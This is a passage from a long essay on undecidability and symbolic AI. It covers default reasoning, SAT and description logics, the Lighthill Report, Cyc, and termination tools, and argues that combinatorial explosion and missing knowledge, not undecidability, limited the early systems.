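Someone who wants to prove a theorem loses little if the prover cannot confirm that a conclusion does not follow. Everyday reasoning constantly needs such confirmation, because most everyday rules have exceptions. "All birds fly" is false, since penguins don't, but a person who knows only that Tweety is a bird reasonably expects Tweety to fly. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980), Raymond Reiter formalized such rules. Under his version of the bird rule, if bird(x) holds and flies(x) is consistent with what the system believes, the system concludes flies(x). "Consistent" means that "not flies(x)" does not follow from those beliefs.

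Suppose the knowledge base contains bird(Tweety) and "for all x, if penguin(x), then not flies(x)". "Not flies(Tweety)" does not follow, so the system concludes that Tweety flies. If penguin(Tweety) is then added, "not flies(Tweety)" does follow and the system has to withdraw its conclusion, whereas in ordinary first-order logic a new premise never removes a conclusion.

With several defaults, the consistency check must also cover the conclusions that other defaults add. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a system reasoning about someone who is both can apply either default, but applying one blocks the other. Reiter's logic allows either resulting set of beliefs.

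Using a default requires a "no" to the question of whether an exception can be proved, and no program can confirm every correct "no". Reiter proved that, for this reason, default reasoning in first-order logic is not even semi-decidable. For example, suppose we take the knowledge base about Tweety, without penguin(Tweety), and add the six sentences that describe the one-counter program, along with "if stopped, then not flies(Tweety)". The default now applies exactly when the program never stops. If the counter starts at 3, the program never stops, so Tweety flies, but a forward search for an exception never finishes. The same construction works for any program, so a method that confirmed every correct default conclusion would also confirm every endless run. Running the programs confirms every run that stops, so the two together would solve the halting problem.

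This supports premise 4, that the failures matter enough to prevent general intelligence, better than the failures of theorem provers do, because a default reasoner that waits for certainty may get stuck on a routine conclusion rather than an obscure theorem. But Reiter's result, like the theorem about halting, doesn't show how often this will happen. Without the artificial addition, the check on Tweety takes a moment. In a large knowledge base, the search for exceptions may well be too slow even if it is certain to end, but that is a problem of intractability.

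A reasoner can still act on the best conclusion it has found so far. It can search for a limited time for evidence that Tweety is an exception, assume that Tweety flies if it finds none, and withdraw the assumption if a longer search finds some. With a single default and fixed knowledge, such a system changes its answer at most once and is eventually right. This does not contradict Reiter's theorem, because no program can determine in every case whether the answer will still change. Reiter himself wrote that any computational treatment of defaults would have to rely partly on heuristics and would sometimes produce mistaken beliefs, and he pointed out that human common sense is faulty too.

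This makes the system unsound, because it may act on a conclusion that its own stored knowledge refutes, and it may have drawn further conclusions from it by the time it finds the exception. Its conclusions also depend on how long it searches, so a fast computer and a slow one with the same knowledge can reach different conclusions. Such errors matter little for Tweety, but "the patient tolerates penicillin unless something in the records indicates otherwise" has the same form, and a missed exception could be fatal. For such rules, a designer can make the system finish its search before it acts, and accept that it will sometimes output "unknown" when the drug was safe. The designer can also write the rules in a restricted language in which the search always ends.

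## Decidable languages and what they cost

A designer who wants every search to end can choose a language in which logical consequence is decidable. If Premise 1 is true, a general symbolic AI does not have this choice, because it must reason in a language about as expressive as first-order logic. The truth of Premise 1 depends on what decidable languages cannot express and on how long reasoning in them takes.

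### Decidable but intractable

Propositional logic is the simplest decidable language. Its formulas join statements such as A, B and C with "and", "or" and "not". Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the statements makes a given formula true. With n statements there are 2ⁿ choices, and a program can try them all. The same program can decide logical consequence, because a conclusion follows exactly when no choice makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

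For 100 statements there are about 10³⁰ choices, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is only 10,000. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it and intractable otherwise. This convention concerns the worst case, so an intractable problem may still have many easy instances.

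Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. A decision problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For SAT, the evidence is an assignment of truth values to the variables that makes the formula true. SAT is NP-complete because it is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nearly all specialists believe no such algorithm exists.

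Presburger arithmetic is decidable, but any algorithm that decides it is provably slow on some sentences. It consists of first-order sentences about whole numbers that use addition but never multiply one variable by another. For example, "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1" means that every number is even or odd. Mojżesz Presburger found an algorithm in 1929 that decides all such sentences. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such algorithm needs at least 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ steps on the worst sentences of length n, where c is a positive constant. If cn is 10, this bound has 309 digits. Allowing multiplication of variables makes the problem undecidable.

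To someone waiting for an answer, a decidable problem that needs that many steps looks the same as an undecidable one. But worst cases can be rare, and SAT solvers show how much this matters. A modern solver guesses a value for one statement, works out the consequences, and records a new clause when it reaches a contradiction. For example, given the clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or C" and "not A or not C", a solver might guess that A is true. The third clause then forces C to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so the solver records "not A" as a new clause. Now the first clause forces B to be true and the second forces it to be false. This contradiction doesn't depend on a guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver has established this without trying all eight combinations of values. In a large formula, one recorded clause can eliminate an enormous number of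 combinations.

The annual SAT Competition tests solvers on hard formulas, many with hundreds of thousands of statements. Its main track had 400 problems each year from 2023 to 2025, according to *SAT-ACT* (2026). *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) reports that the 2025 winner solved 327 of that year's problems, or 82%, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The current rules, in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, require solvers to supply a certificate for every answer so that a separate program can check it.

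The remaining unsolved problems are hard to solve even with much more computing. In 2026 the best solver on a single processor core solved 276 problems, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). The institute's parallel solver Mallob solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds, so five times as much computing solved one more problem. Neural guidance also helped less than it did for the theorem prover Vampire. *SAT-ACT* found that when a neural network helped the solver CaDiCaL with its guesses, the number of problems solved rose from 768 to 773 out of 1,200.

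### The trade-off between expressiveness and tractability

Good performance on most questions may not be enough. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, imagined a robot that must query its knowledge base about whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before acting. If the reasoner gets stuck on such a question, the robot cannot act. Nobody could promise that this would be rare without being able to say what an average question would look like.

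A faster prover gives no guarantee either, and a time limit makes the answers depend on the prover as well as on what the stored sentences mean. Levesque and Brachman preferred to limit what the knowledge base can express. They argued that correct automated reasoning becomes harder as the language becomes more expressive. This trade-off also applies to English and to any other language that can express everything first-order logic can.

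In their view, first-order logic is useful in AI mainly because it can leave details unspecified. For example, "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" does not specify which. A standard database is fast because it cannot store such a sentence. If it lists csc248 and csc373 as the only computer science courses, a program finds the number of courses by counting rows. Suppose instead that we know of these two courses, that at least one of csc148 and csc149 is also a computer science course, and that csc373 is the department's only course with an odd number. Then csc149 is not a computer science course, so csc148 must be one, and there are three in all. Finding this total takes reasoning, because no row lists csc148.

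A very small addition to a language can make it much harder to reason in. Levesque and Brachman compared two languages for describing classes of things. The smaller one has descriptions such as "person with a child" and "person whose every friend is a doctor", and can join them with "and". An algorithm can decide whether one description is a special case of another in about n² steps, where n is the length of the descriptions. The larger language can also narrow a relation, for example from "friend" to "male friend", which makes the same question at least as hard as deciding logical consequence in propositional logic.

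Neither language contains "or" or "not", but narrowing has a similar effect. Suppose that all of Ann's children who have a male friend are tall, and that all of her children whose male friends are all doctors are tall. It follows that all of Ann's children are tall. A child with no male friend meets the second condition, because that child has no male friend who isn't a doctor. To reach the conclusion, a reasoner must consider two cases, children with a male friend and children without one, and with n independent conditions of this kind there may be 2ⁿ combinations. In lecture slides from twenty years later, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list the need for case analysis as a major source of difficulty.

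### From KL-ONE to OWL 2

Languages of this kind developed into description logics. These define a concept, such as "parent", using other concepts and relations, called roles, such as "child". Their reasoners specialise in classification, which means finding which concepts are special cases of others.

KL-ONE, an influential ancestor of description logics from the late 1970s, turned out to be too expressive. According to lecture slides by Nebel, Wölfl and Ragni, people had hoped for an algorithm that would find every subsumption relationship between its concepts. Schmidt-Schauß (1988) proved in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable* that no such algorithm exists. The cause is a construction stating that two chains of roles lead to the same things, for example that a firm's owner and its director have the same lawyers.

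The proof uses the word problem for groups. The task is to decide whether an equation between strings of letters, such as aab = baa, follows from given equations, such as ab = ba, by replacing equals with equals. Here it does, because aab turns into aba and then into baa. Pyotr Novikov and William Boone had proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can answer every such question. Schmidt-Schauß turned each letter into a role and each string into a chain of roles, so that an equation became a statement that two chains lead to the same things. An algorithm for classifying KL-ONE concepts would therefore solve the word problem. If every role can have only one value, like "mother" but unlike "child", classification is decidable and about as hard as propositional consequence.

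The EL family of description logics keeps little more than concept names, "and" and "some". It is the basis of SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records with hundreds of thousands of medical concepts. The 2012 version is written in an extension called EL++, according to *Completion Reasoning Emulation for the Description Logic EL+* (2019). A miniature terminology of the same type could contain these sentences:

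| | Stored sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Influenza pneumonia is pneumonia that has some influenza virus as its cause. |
| 2 | Every influenza virus is a virus. |
| 3 | Every pneumonia is a disease that has some lung as its site. |
| 4 | A viral disease is a disease that has some virus as its cause. |
| 5 | A lung disease is a disease that has some lung as its site. |

The reasoner derives two classifications that nobody had to enter by hand. Sentences 1 and 3 imply that influenza pneumonia is a disease whose site is a lung, so it is a lung disease by sentence 5. Sentences 1 and 2 imply that its cause is a virus, so it is a viral disease by sentence 4.

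The process always ends quickly because, after naming the parts of long definitions, the reasoner needs only statements of the forms "every A is a B" and "every A has some B as its r". With n concept names and m roles, there are at most n² statements of the first form and mn² of the second. *On Free Description Logics with Definite Descriptions* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to prove that reasoning in an extension of EL takes polynomial time. The EL reasoner finishes even when given "every place is inside some place", though a similar sentence sent a program into an endless derivation earlier, because it records once that places are inside places and does not create a new place each time.

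Some default reasoning also becomes manageable. In full first-order logic, Reiter's defaults are not even semi-decidable. In *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure*, Casini, Straccia and Meyer (2018) apply a different account of rules with exceptions, rational closure, to a language of the EL family. Their method needs only a series of ordinary classifications and runs in polynomial time. So the difficulty of checking for exceptions comes largely from the language used to state the rules.

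In exchange, EL omits "or" and "not". *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (Doyle and Patil, 1991) gives a medical example of a definition that EL cannot express. Essential hypertension is defined as hypertension that does not result from any of the known causes. An EL terminology can include the term and state that every case of it is hypertension. But if a doctor has ruled out all the known causes of a patient's hypertension, the reasoner cannot conclude that it is essential hypertension.

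More expressive description logics can define it and remain decidable. Nebel and colleagues explain that many of them translate into first-order logic with only two variables, which is decidable. (McCarthy's rule about "at" uses three.) One of the most expressive is SROIQ, which has "or", "not", "for all", counting, and chains of roles under restrictions that keep it decidable. It underlies OWL 2, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. But reasoning in SROIQ is N2ExpTime-complete, which means that in the worst case it takes doubly exponential time even on an imaginary machine that always guesses right when it has a choice.

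Reasoners for such languages are usable in practice but less predictable. *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics* (2014) compared three of them on existing ontologies and found negligible differences on most. However, each reasoner's running time could vary between runs on the same ontology, probably because the order of its steps varied.

### Finite worlds of unknown size

Levesque and Brachman noted that knowledge bases usually describe finitely many things, but considering only finite worlds does not make full first-order logic decidable. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in some finite world.

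The proof again translates programs into logic. For any program, we can write a sentence stating that there is a first moment, that the program's rules lead from each moment to the next, and that the program has stopped at the last moment. For the one-counter program from earlier, started at 2, this sentence is true in a world with four moments. The program is on line 1 with 2 in the counter, then on line 2 with 1, then on line 1 with 0, and then it has stopped. If the counter starts at 3, the program never stops, so no finite series of moments can end with the program stopped. A program's sentence is true in some finite world exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given sentence is true in some finite world would also decide the halting problem.

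There is a complete proof method for truth in all worlds, but there cannot be one for truth in all finite worlds. Running a complete method for finite worlds alongside a finite model finder would decide whether a sentence is true in some finite world, which no algorithm can do.

A fixed limit on the number of objects restores decidability, because a program can then check every possible world. With ten objects and the single predicate "at", there are 100 ordered pairs for which "at" may be true or false, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, or about 10³⁰. Programs usually translate a question about these worlds into a propositional formula and pass it to a SAT solver. This works well when someone knows the limit in advance, which is often not the case for a general reasoner.

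### The case for expressive languages

Doyle and Patil thought that restricting a language until classification took polynomial time defeated the purpose of a general system. KL-ONE's restricted successors could not define a legally employable person in the United States as someone of employable age who is either a citizen or a legal immigrant. Nor could they define a person at risk of infection as someone in contact with a person who is infected or also at risk. When a language cannot express a definition, users can enter only the concept's name, and the classifier cannot work out what belongs under it.

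Researchers who rebuilt ABEL, a program that diagnosed acid-base disorders, in one of these languages found that the language could classify fewer than a third of the concepts. That is strong evidence against the language as a general tool, but a richer one would not have classified all the rest, because some of the concepts were natural kinds, which, like "cat", have no exact definition in any language.

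Doyle and Patil also rejected judging a reasoner by its worst case. A system that calls a reasoner can interrupt it, just as people abort a program that takes too long, so the robot need not stand still. They recommended fully expressive languages with incomplete classification, and wanted the reasoner to compare the value of an answer with the resources needed to find it. The classifier of NIKL, the language used for ABEL, was incomplete, and they reported that this had not seemed to matter in practice. Their proposal does not resolve Levesque and Brachman's worry that users of an incomplete reasoner will find it hard to know which conclusions it will miss.

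*The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (Moore, 1982) had earlier defended expressive logic with an example. Of three blocks in a row, the first is green, the third is blue, and the colour of the second is unknown. The question is whether a green block is next to one that is not green. If the second block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it is not, the green first block is next to it, so the answer is yes in both cases. A doctor reasons in the same way when two possible diagnoses call for the same treatment. Moore knew of no AI system without an explicit basis in logic that could do this, and concluded that a general-purpose language needs at least all of first-order logic. He blamed the failures of early theorem provers on poor control of the search, such as using every rule backward when some work better forward.

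The puzzle shows that a general reasoner needs "or" and "not", which EL lacks, but it doesn't show that the reasoner needs an undecidable language. The puzzle has only one unknown, a program can settle it by checking two cases, and SROIQ can express it. Moore's broader argument is better. He argued that incomplete knowledge can turn up in any subject, so a designer cannot safely rule out a construction in advance. Levesque and Brachman replied in part that people seem to handle very incomplete knowledge only by switching into a special mode for logic puzzles, and that a geography book, for instance, rarely calls for that mode.

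### What later practice supports

Large terminologies have tended to use restricted languages. SNOMED CT is a major application of the kind that Doyle and Patil expected such languages to serve badly. Unlike the languages they criticised, however, EL drops "for all" and counting, and EL++ adds rules about chains of roles, which medicine needs. Doyle and Patil had wanted to tell a classifier that a disease of part of an organ is a disease of the organ, so that it would place diseases of the nephrons under kidney diseases. EL++ can express such a rule, and reasoning in it still takes only polynomial time. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) uses the same language to describe the risks of medical devices.

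Other designers have accepted much worse guarantees. OWL 2 is decidable, but its worst-case complexity is far higher than Levesque and Brachman would have allowed in a component that must answer promptly. General theorem provers, termination provers and the common-sense project Cyc all use undecidable languages or work on undecidable problems, and their reasoning is incomplete. Eiter calls NP-hardness "the kiss of death" for early symbolic systems, yet credits enormous advances in SAT solving with driving the later success of verification. SAT is itself NP-hard, so its worst-case complexity was a poor guide to what solvers would achieve.

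For a general reasoner, this record favours Moore, and Doyle and Patil. The decidable languages that work best were fitted to a subject or a type of question that their designers knew beforehand, and designers of a general system cannot count on knowing this. Premise 1 is therefore plausible as a claim about what such a system must be able to state. But the system does not have to do all its reasoning in its most expressive language. Krypton, which Brachman and Levesque helped to develop in the 1980s, combined a theorem prover for first-order logic with a fast classifier for descriptions, although the prover could have done the classifier's job more slowly. In a design like this, questions that fit the restricted language always get an answer, and undecidability affects only the others. It is much less clear how many everyday questions would fit. In 2005 Brachman and Levesque still listed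 "when is easy reasoning adequate" among the field's unanswered questions.

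## What stopped the early symbolic systems

The researchers who built, defended and attacked the early symbolic systems wrote a great deal about what went wrong with them. They all had access to Church and Turing's theorem, so they could have cited undecidability if it had been holding their programs back. They mostly gave other reasons, which would apply equally to systems that used a decidable language.

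### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other scientists. Lighthill found disappointment in every part of the field and singled out one general cause, a failure to recognise "the implications of the combinatorial explosion". As a knowledge base grows, the number of ways to combine its contents grows explosively. Because of the survey, much of the British academic establishment, including the Council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

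The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who defended AI in one of the replies, restated the problem as a count of paths. If a program has n options at each step and the solution takes r steps, it has nʳ paths to try. The table assumes a computer that tries a million paths per second, which is generous for 1973.

| Options per step | Steps | Paths | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | about 3 hours |
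| 10 | 15 | 10¹⁵ | about 32 years |
| 10 | 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 100 | 10 | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 2 | 20 | about 10⁶ | about 1 second |

If a larger knowledge base raises the number of options at each step from 10 to 100, a ten-step problem becomes as hard as a twenty-step problem was before. With ten options per step, a computer a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time. A good heuristic, a rule of thumb that discards unpromising options, helps far more than faster hardware. If it leaves two of the ten options at each step, the twenty-step search takes a second, although the heuristic may discard the right path.

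This calculation does not involve undecidability, because there are finitely many paths of each length and a program can try them all and stop. Lighthill saw the same combinatorial explosion in speech recognition, where programs could learn only a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. He also expected it to prevent anyone from extending Terry Winograd's program for conversing about blocks on a table top to a much wider subject.

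In his survey, Lighthill recalled that researchers in the 1950s and early 1960s were optimistic about theorem-proving algorithms suggested by "the decidability propositions of mathematical logic", starting with the completeness theorem. But the theorem does not guarantee that a search will find a proof within a human lifetime. According to Lighthill, the people most involved blamed the combinatorial explosion for their disappointment.

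Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when programmers built in extensive knowledge of the subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out molecular structures from mass-spectrometer data. He thought this was a setback for AI, since the intelligence came from the programmers. Sutherland replied that learning how to express and use such knowledge was one of the field's aims, and that nobody could yet tell whether heuristics would work with very large knowledge bases.

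McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He admitted that some had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems, but he thought Lighthill had missed the harder problem of how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. He and Lighthill disagreed about whether AI deserved support, but neither expected unguided search to work.

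### Expert systems and the cost of knowledge

Expert systems kept to narrow subjects and used rules supplied by specialists, an approach Lighthill had found to work. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the largest symbolic project, mentions that one such system, XCON, saved the computer maker DEC $40 million a year.

But people had to write the rules. The builders of Cyc estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including getting it from an expert and testing it. At that rate, 10,000 rules would take one person almost seven years of full-time work. According to Liu, expert systems were also widely thought to become hard to manage at around 10,000 rules.

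Expert systems were also brittle, failing badly on cases slightly outside their subject. In a standard example, someone tells a medical program that a rusty car has reddish spots, and the program diagnoses measles. Its rules leave out the fact that only living things catch diseases, because no doctor would think to say so. A perfect decider for first-order logic would make the same diagnosis, since the diagnosis follows from the rules. The fault is the missing knowledge, and each new rule fills only a gap that somebody has noticed.

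### The quarrel inside the logic camp

McCarthy, Moore, Pat Hayes and others wanted to supply the missing knowledge by writing down common sense in logic. Drew McDermott had belonged to this group (Reichgelt, 1987) before he attacked its programme in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, described McDermott's targets as the views "that most reasoning is deductive" and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. If most reasoning is not deductive, even an instant and infallible theorem prover would be of limited use. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects the exhaust has made a good guess that does not follow from anything the mechanic knows.

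Default rules were supposed to extend logic to such cases, but McDermott had already found a serious problem with them. In 1986 he and Steve Hanks described what became known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Under two default rules, a loaded gun normally stays loaded and a living person normally stays alive. Everyone expects Fred to die, which breaks the second default. But the rules equally allow the conclusion that the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived, which breaks only the first. The standard logics of default reasoning gave no reason to prefer the expected outcome. The example has so few facts and moments that a program can list every possibility, so the difficulty was in stating what people know about time, not in undecidability.

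The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed McDermott's paper with replies. Doyle largely agreed with him. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared him to a disillusioned but reasonable Communist. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had understated the problems with logic.

McCarthy remained optimistic, but in his working notes, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he conceded that some of the difficulties were real and might take a long time to solve. The notes begin with four difficulties. The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from working, such as a potato in a car's exhaust pipe. The frame problem is how to state concisely everything that an action leaves unchanged. The other two are context and "temporal preference", which the Yale shooting problem illustrates. In a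 companion file, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy admitted that it was not obvious how to set up a general logical framework for everyday physics.

Nils Nilsson and Lawrence Birnbaum continued the quarrel in 1991. Nilsson defended the logical approach but conceded that successful systems would probably combine several techniques. Birnbaum replied that logicists did not treat theirs as one approach among many, because they expected everything else in AI to be expressed in logic eventually. He also complained that they ignored how people reason from concrete cases, as a lawyer does from a precedent. They disagreed about how much of thinking logic can describe, a question that the decidability of first-order logic would not settle.

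### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to supply it by hand. He expected that once a program had enough, it could learn the rest by reading. In 1995 he moved the project to his own company, Cycorp. By Liu's count, Cyc has taken 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million rules and other assertions, at roughly $7 each.

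*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found knowledge to enter. They took sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to understand them, in this case that horses have heads and barns do not. They then made each item as general as they could. Stating separately that the 10,000 most common kinds of living things are distinct from one another would have taken about a hundred million statements. Instead, the staff linked Cyc to the biological classification and added one rule, which assumes that two groups do not overlap unless one is part of the other.

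Cyc is a good test of the undecidability argument because Lenat refused to restrict its language. That language, CycL, goes beyond first-order logic to higher-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties and relations. CycL allows statements about other statements too, so it can express what one person hopes another believes. Under its standard interpretation, higher-order logic has no complete proof method, so it is not even semi-decidable. In theory, Cyc faced a harder inference problem than any system limited to first-order logic.

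Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat seemed at first to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. In *Douglas Lenat*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat distinguished the question of how a machine can draw conclusions at all, which he thought formal logic had answered, from how to draw them quickly enough.

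Cyc's builders dealt with slow inference by storing the same knowledge in several forms. People write and read it in CycL, while specialised modules use copies in formats suited to particular kinds of questions. There were 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations like "at" in McCarthy's airport example by working out every consequence in advance and storing the results. It can then look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in one step, where a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links. If an entry is missing, the module can quickly answer "no". Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical ones.

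On a harder question, the module that can make progress most efficiently takes a step, and then all the modules assess what remains. Each module estimates how long it will need, and Cyc interrupts it if it takes longer. If the whole attempt exceeds its budget, Cyc suspends work on the question, which amounts to a partial decider returning "unknown".

Cyc handles exceptions in a similarly practical way. Nearly all its rules are true only by default, so it collects the arguments it can find for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. It does this without first proving that no exception exists, since Reiter showed that such a proof is impossible in general. Suppose that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, and that most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. (The example is from Lenat and Marcus, and its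 claim about Vitoria need not be accurate.) Cyc uses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. It may still miss an exception that a longer search would have found.

Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which it used only when everything else had failed. Lenat reported in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had timed out after reaching it. The team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

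The footnote is good evidence that Cyc's general prover was useless at this scale, and also that losing it did not matter much, since Cyc's remaining problems were elsewhere. The evidence is limited, however. The prover received only queries that every other module had failed to answer, a timeout does not show whether a proof existed, and nobody outside the company could examine the queries.

### Why critics call Cyc a failure

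The plainest criticism of Cyc is that it never began to learn by itself. In 1991 a journalist reported that Lenat hoped Cyc would reach about ten million facts in 1994 or 1995 and then learn more easily by reading than from its staff. In 2001 Lenat expected 100 million assertions by 2007, which he thought would match what a typical person knows. Neither happened, and in 2025 Liu found no sign that Cyc would ever achieve general intelligence.

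The obstacle was getting the systems to understand English. A reader needs common sense to see that "pen" means different things in "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen". Lenat expected a large stock of common sense to make reading possible, but 30 million assertions were not enough. In 2023 the staff were still checking each new axiom by hand. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models might translate English into CycL, and they tried GPT-3 on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. GPT-3 mistakenly represented the date, rather than a person, as what touched the object.

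Critics also doubt that Cyc's commercial uses required common-sense knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors type queries such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". Liu argues that this and Cyc's other known commercial uses amount to ordinary expert systems and database search, which larger companies also sell. Some former employees anonymously claim that programmers often wrote special code for results that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general knowledge. Nobody has verified this claim, but it is consistent with Cyc's large number of modules.

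Secrecy makes Cyc hard to judge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Davis, who is sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote a year later that AI researchers on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other research, possibly because it was a closed system. If so, its isolation resulted partly from how Lenat ran the project and is weaker evidence about the limits of logic.

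Cyc's defenders reply that it does what its critics thought impossible. Lenat and Marcus report that it often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds, in a language far more expressive than its competitors use, and can show where every step came from. As evidence that general knowledge is valuable, Lenat claimed in 2019 that 95% of the assertions used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's queries had already been in Cyc. Both claims come from the seller, but they are specific, and the second would be hard to explain if Cyc were only a collection of separate expert systems. Lenat and Marcus also concede that the breadth of Cyc's knowledge, the quality of its English and the speed of its reasoning are often inadequate.

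The idea behind Cyc still has supporters. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), signed by more than thirty researchers, describes a comprehensive, general-purpose store of knowledge as a goal that persists in AI.

### Competition from learning

Symbolic systems could have survived these problems for longer if they had not faced better competitors, as they did in machine translation. From the 1990s, the software company ABBYY spent more than $80 million on a translator designed to convert each sentence into a hand-built universal representation of its meaning and then into the other language. By the early 2010s, according to Liu, the company had realised it could not compete with Google's system, which learned from examples of translated text.

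Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from such cases in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his view, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way of methods that scale better. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power increases.

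Lighthill had concluded almost the opposite, that general methods fail and built-in knowledge succeeds. Both could be right about their own time, because computers became enormously faster in between. But as the table above shows, speed alone helps a blind search very little. Learning makes the difference because it produces heuristics from data, so experts no longer have to write them. Chess only partly supports Sutton, since Deep Blue used knowledge from chess masters as well as massive search.

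The essay argues from a few well-known cases, and it was written by a researcher whose own approach won. It explains the defeat of hand-written knowledge better than the defeat of symbolic methods in general, because search over explicit symbols is one of the two methods it recommends. Its objection to Cyc would be that people typed in the knowledge, and that objection would be just as strong if CycL were decidable.

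### Explanations that cite the halting problem

Some more recent work, such as *CoreThink*, blames undecidability instead. Someone who takes this view could argue that the pioneers ran into undecidability and mistook it for a combinatorial explosion, because a person waiting for a program to finish can't tell which of the two is the cause.

Undecidability may explain why some individual searches failed, including some of Cyc's million timeouts, but nobody can now check. It does not work as a general explanation, because the same troubles appeared in cases where undecidability could not arise. Chess has finitely many positions, but early chess programs still faced too many to search. The program that diagnoses a rusty car gives its answer promptly, so its problem is not a failure to halt, and the Yale shooting problem arises in an example only a few lines long.

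Lenat and Marcus come closest to blaming undecidability when they describe a "trap" the Cyc team fell into. The team had spent years looking for a fast general algorithm for reasoning in higher-order logic, "which probably doesn't exist". The theorem of Church and Turing rules out an algorithm that settles every question in that logic. But Cyc only needed to answer the questions people asked it, within the time they were willing to wait, and the theorem does not rule that out.

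The team's stated reason for expanding Cyc from 20 modules to more than 1,100 was speed. When Cyc got the right answers too slowly in a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often turned the shortcut into a module. The module for balancing chemical equations, a decidable problem that students solve by hand, came about this way. The theorem does imply that no fixed set of reliable modules could have answered every question in CycL, but that was not the team's reason for adding them.

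## Programs that settle most termination questions

Premise 4 claims that failures due to undecidability matter enough to prevent general intelligence. The halting problem is a cleaner test of this claim than Cyc's timeouts. It is certainly undecidable, programmers care whether their programs halt, and the makers of automatic tools have held competitions since 2004 in which the tools try to answer that question.

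These tools address a harder question than the one in the halting theorem. A program terminates if it stops on every input, so a run that stops settles only one of infinitely many cases. One endless run would prove that the program does not terminate, but nobody can tell that a run is endless just by waiting. No algorithm can confirm every correct "yes" or every correct "no".

A termination tool aims to be a partial decider, which may output "unknown" but never gives a wrong answer. A program that always outputs "unknown" meets this definition but is useless, so a tool's usefulness depends on how often it outputs "unknown" for programs people want to check. No partial decider for halting is the best possible, because anyone can improve it by adding the right answer for the program constructed to contradict it.

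### Ranking functions

To prove that a loop stops on every input, a tool needs an argument that covers all inputs at once. The standard argument, which Turing proposed in 1949, uses a whole-number quantity that falls on every pass through the loop and is never negative when a pass begins. Such a quantity cannot fall forever, so the loop must stop. The rule for calculating the quantity from the program's variables is called a ranking function.

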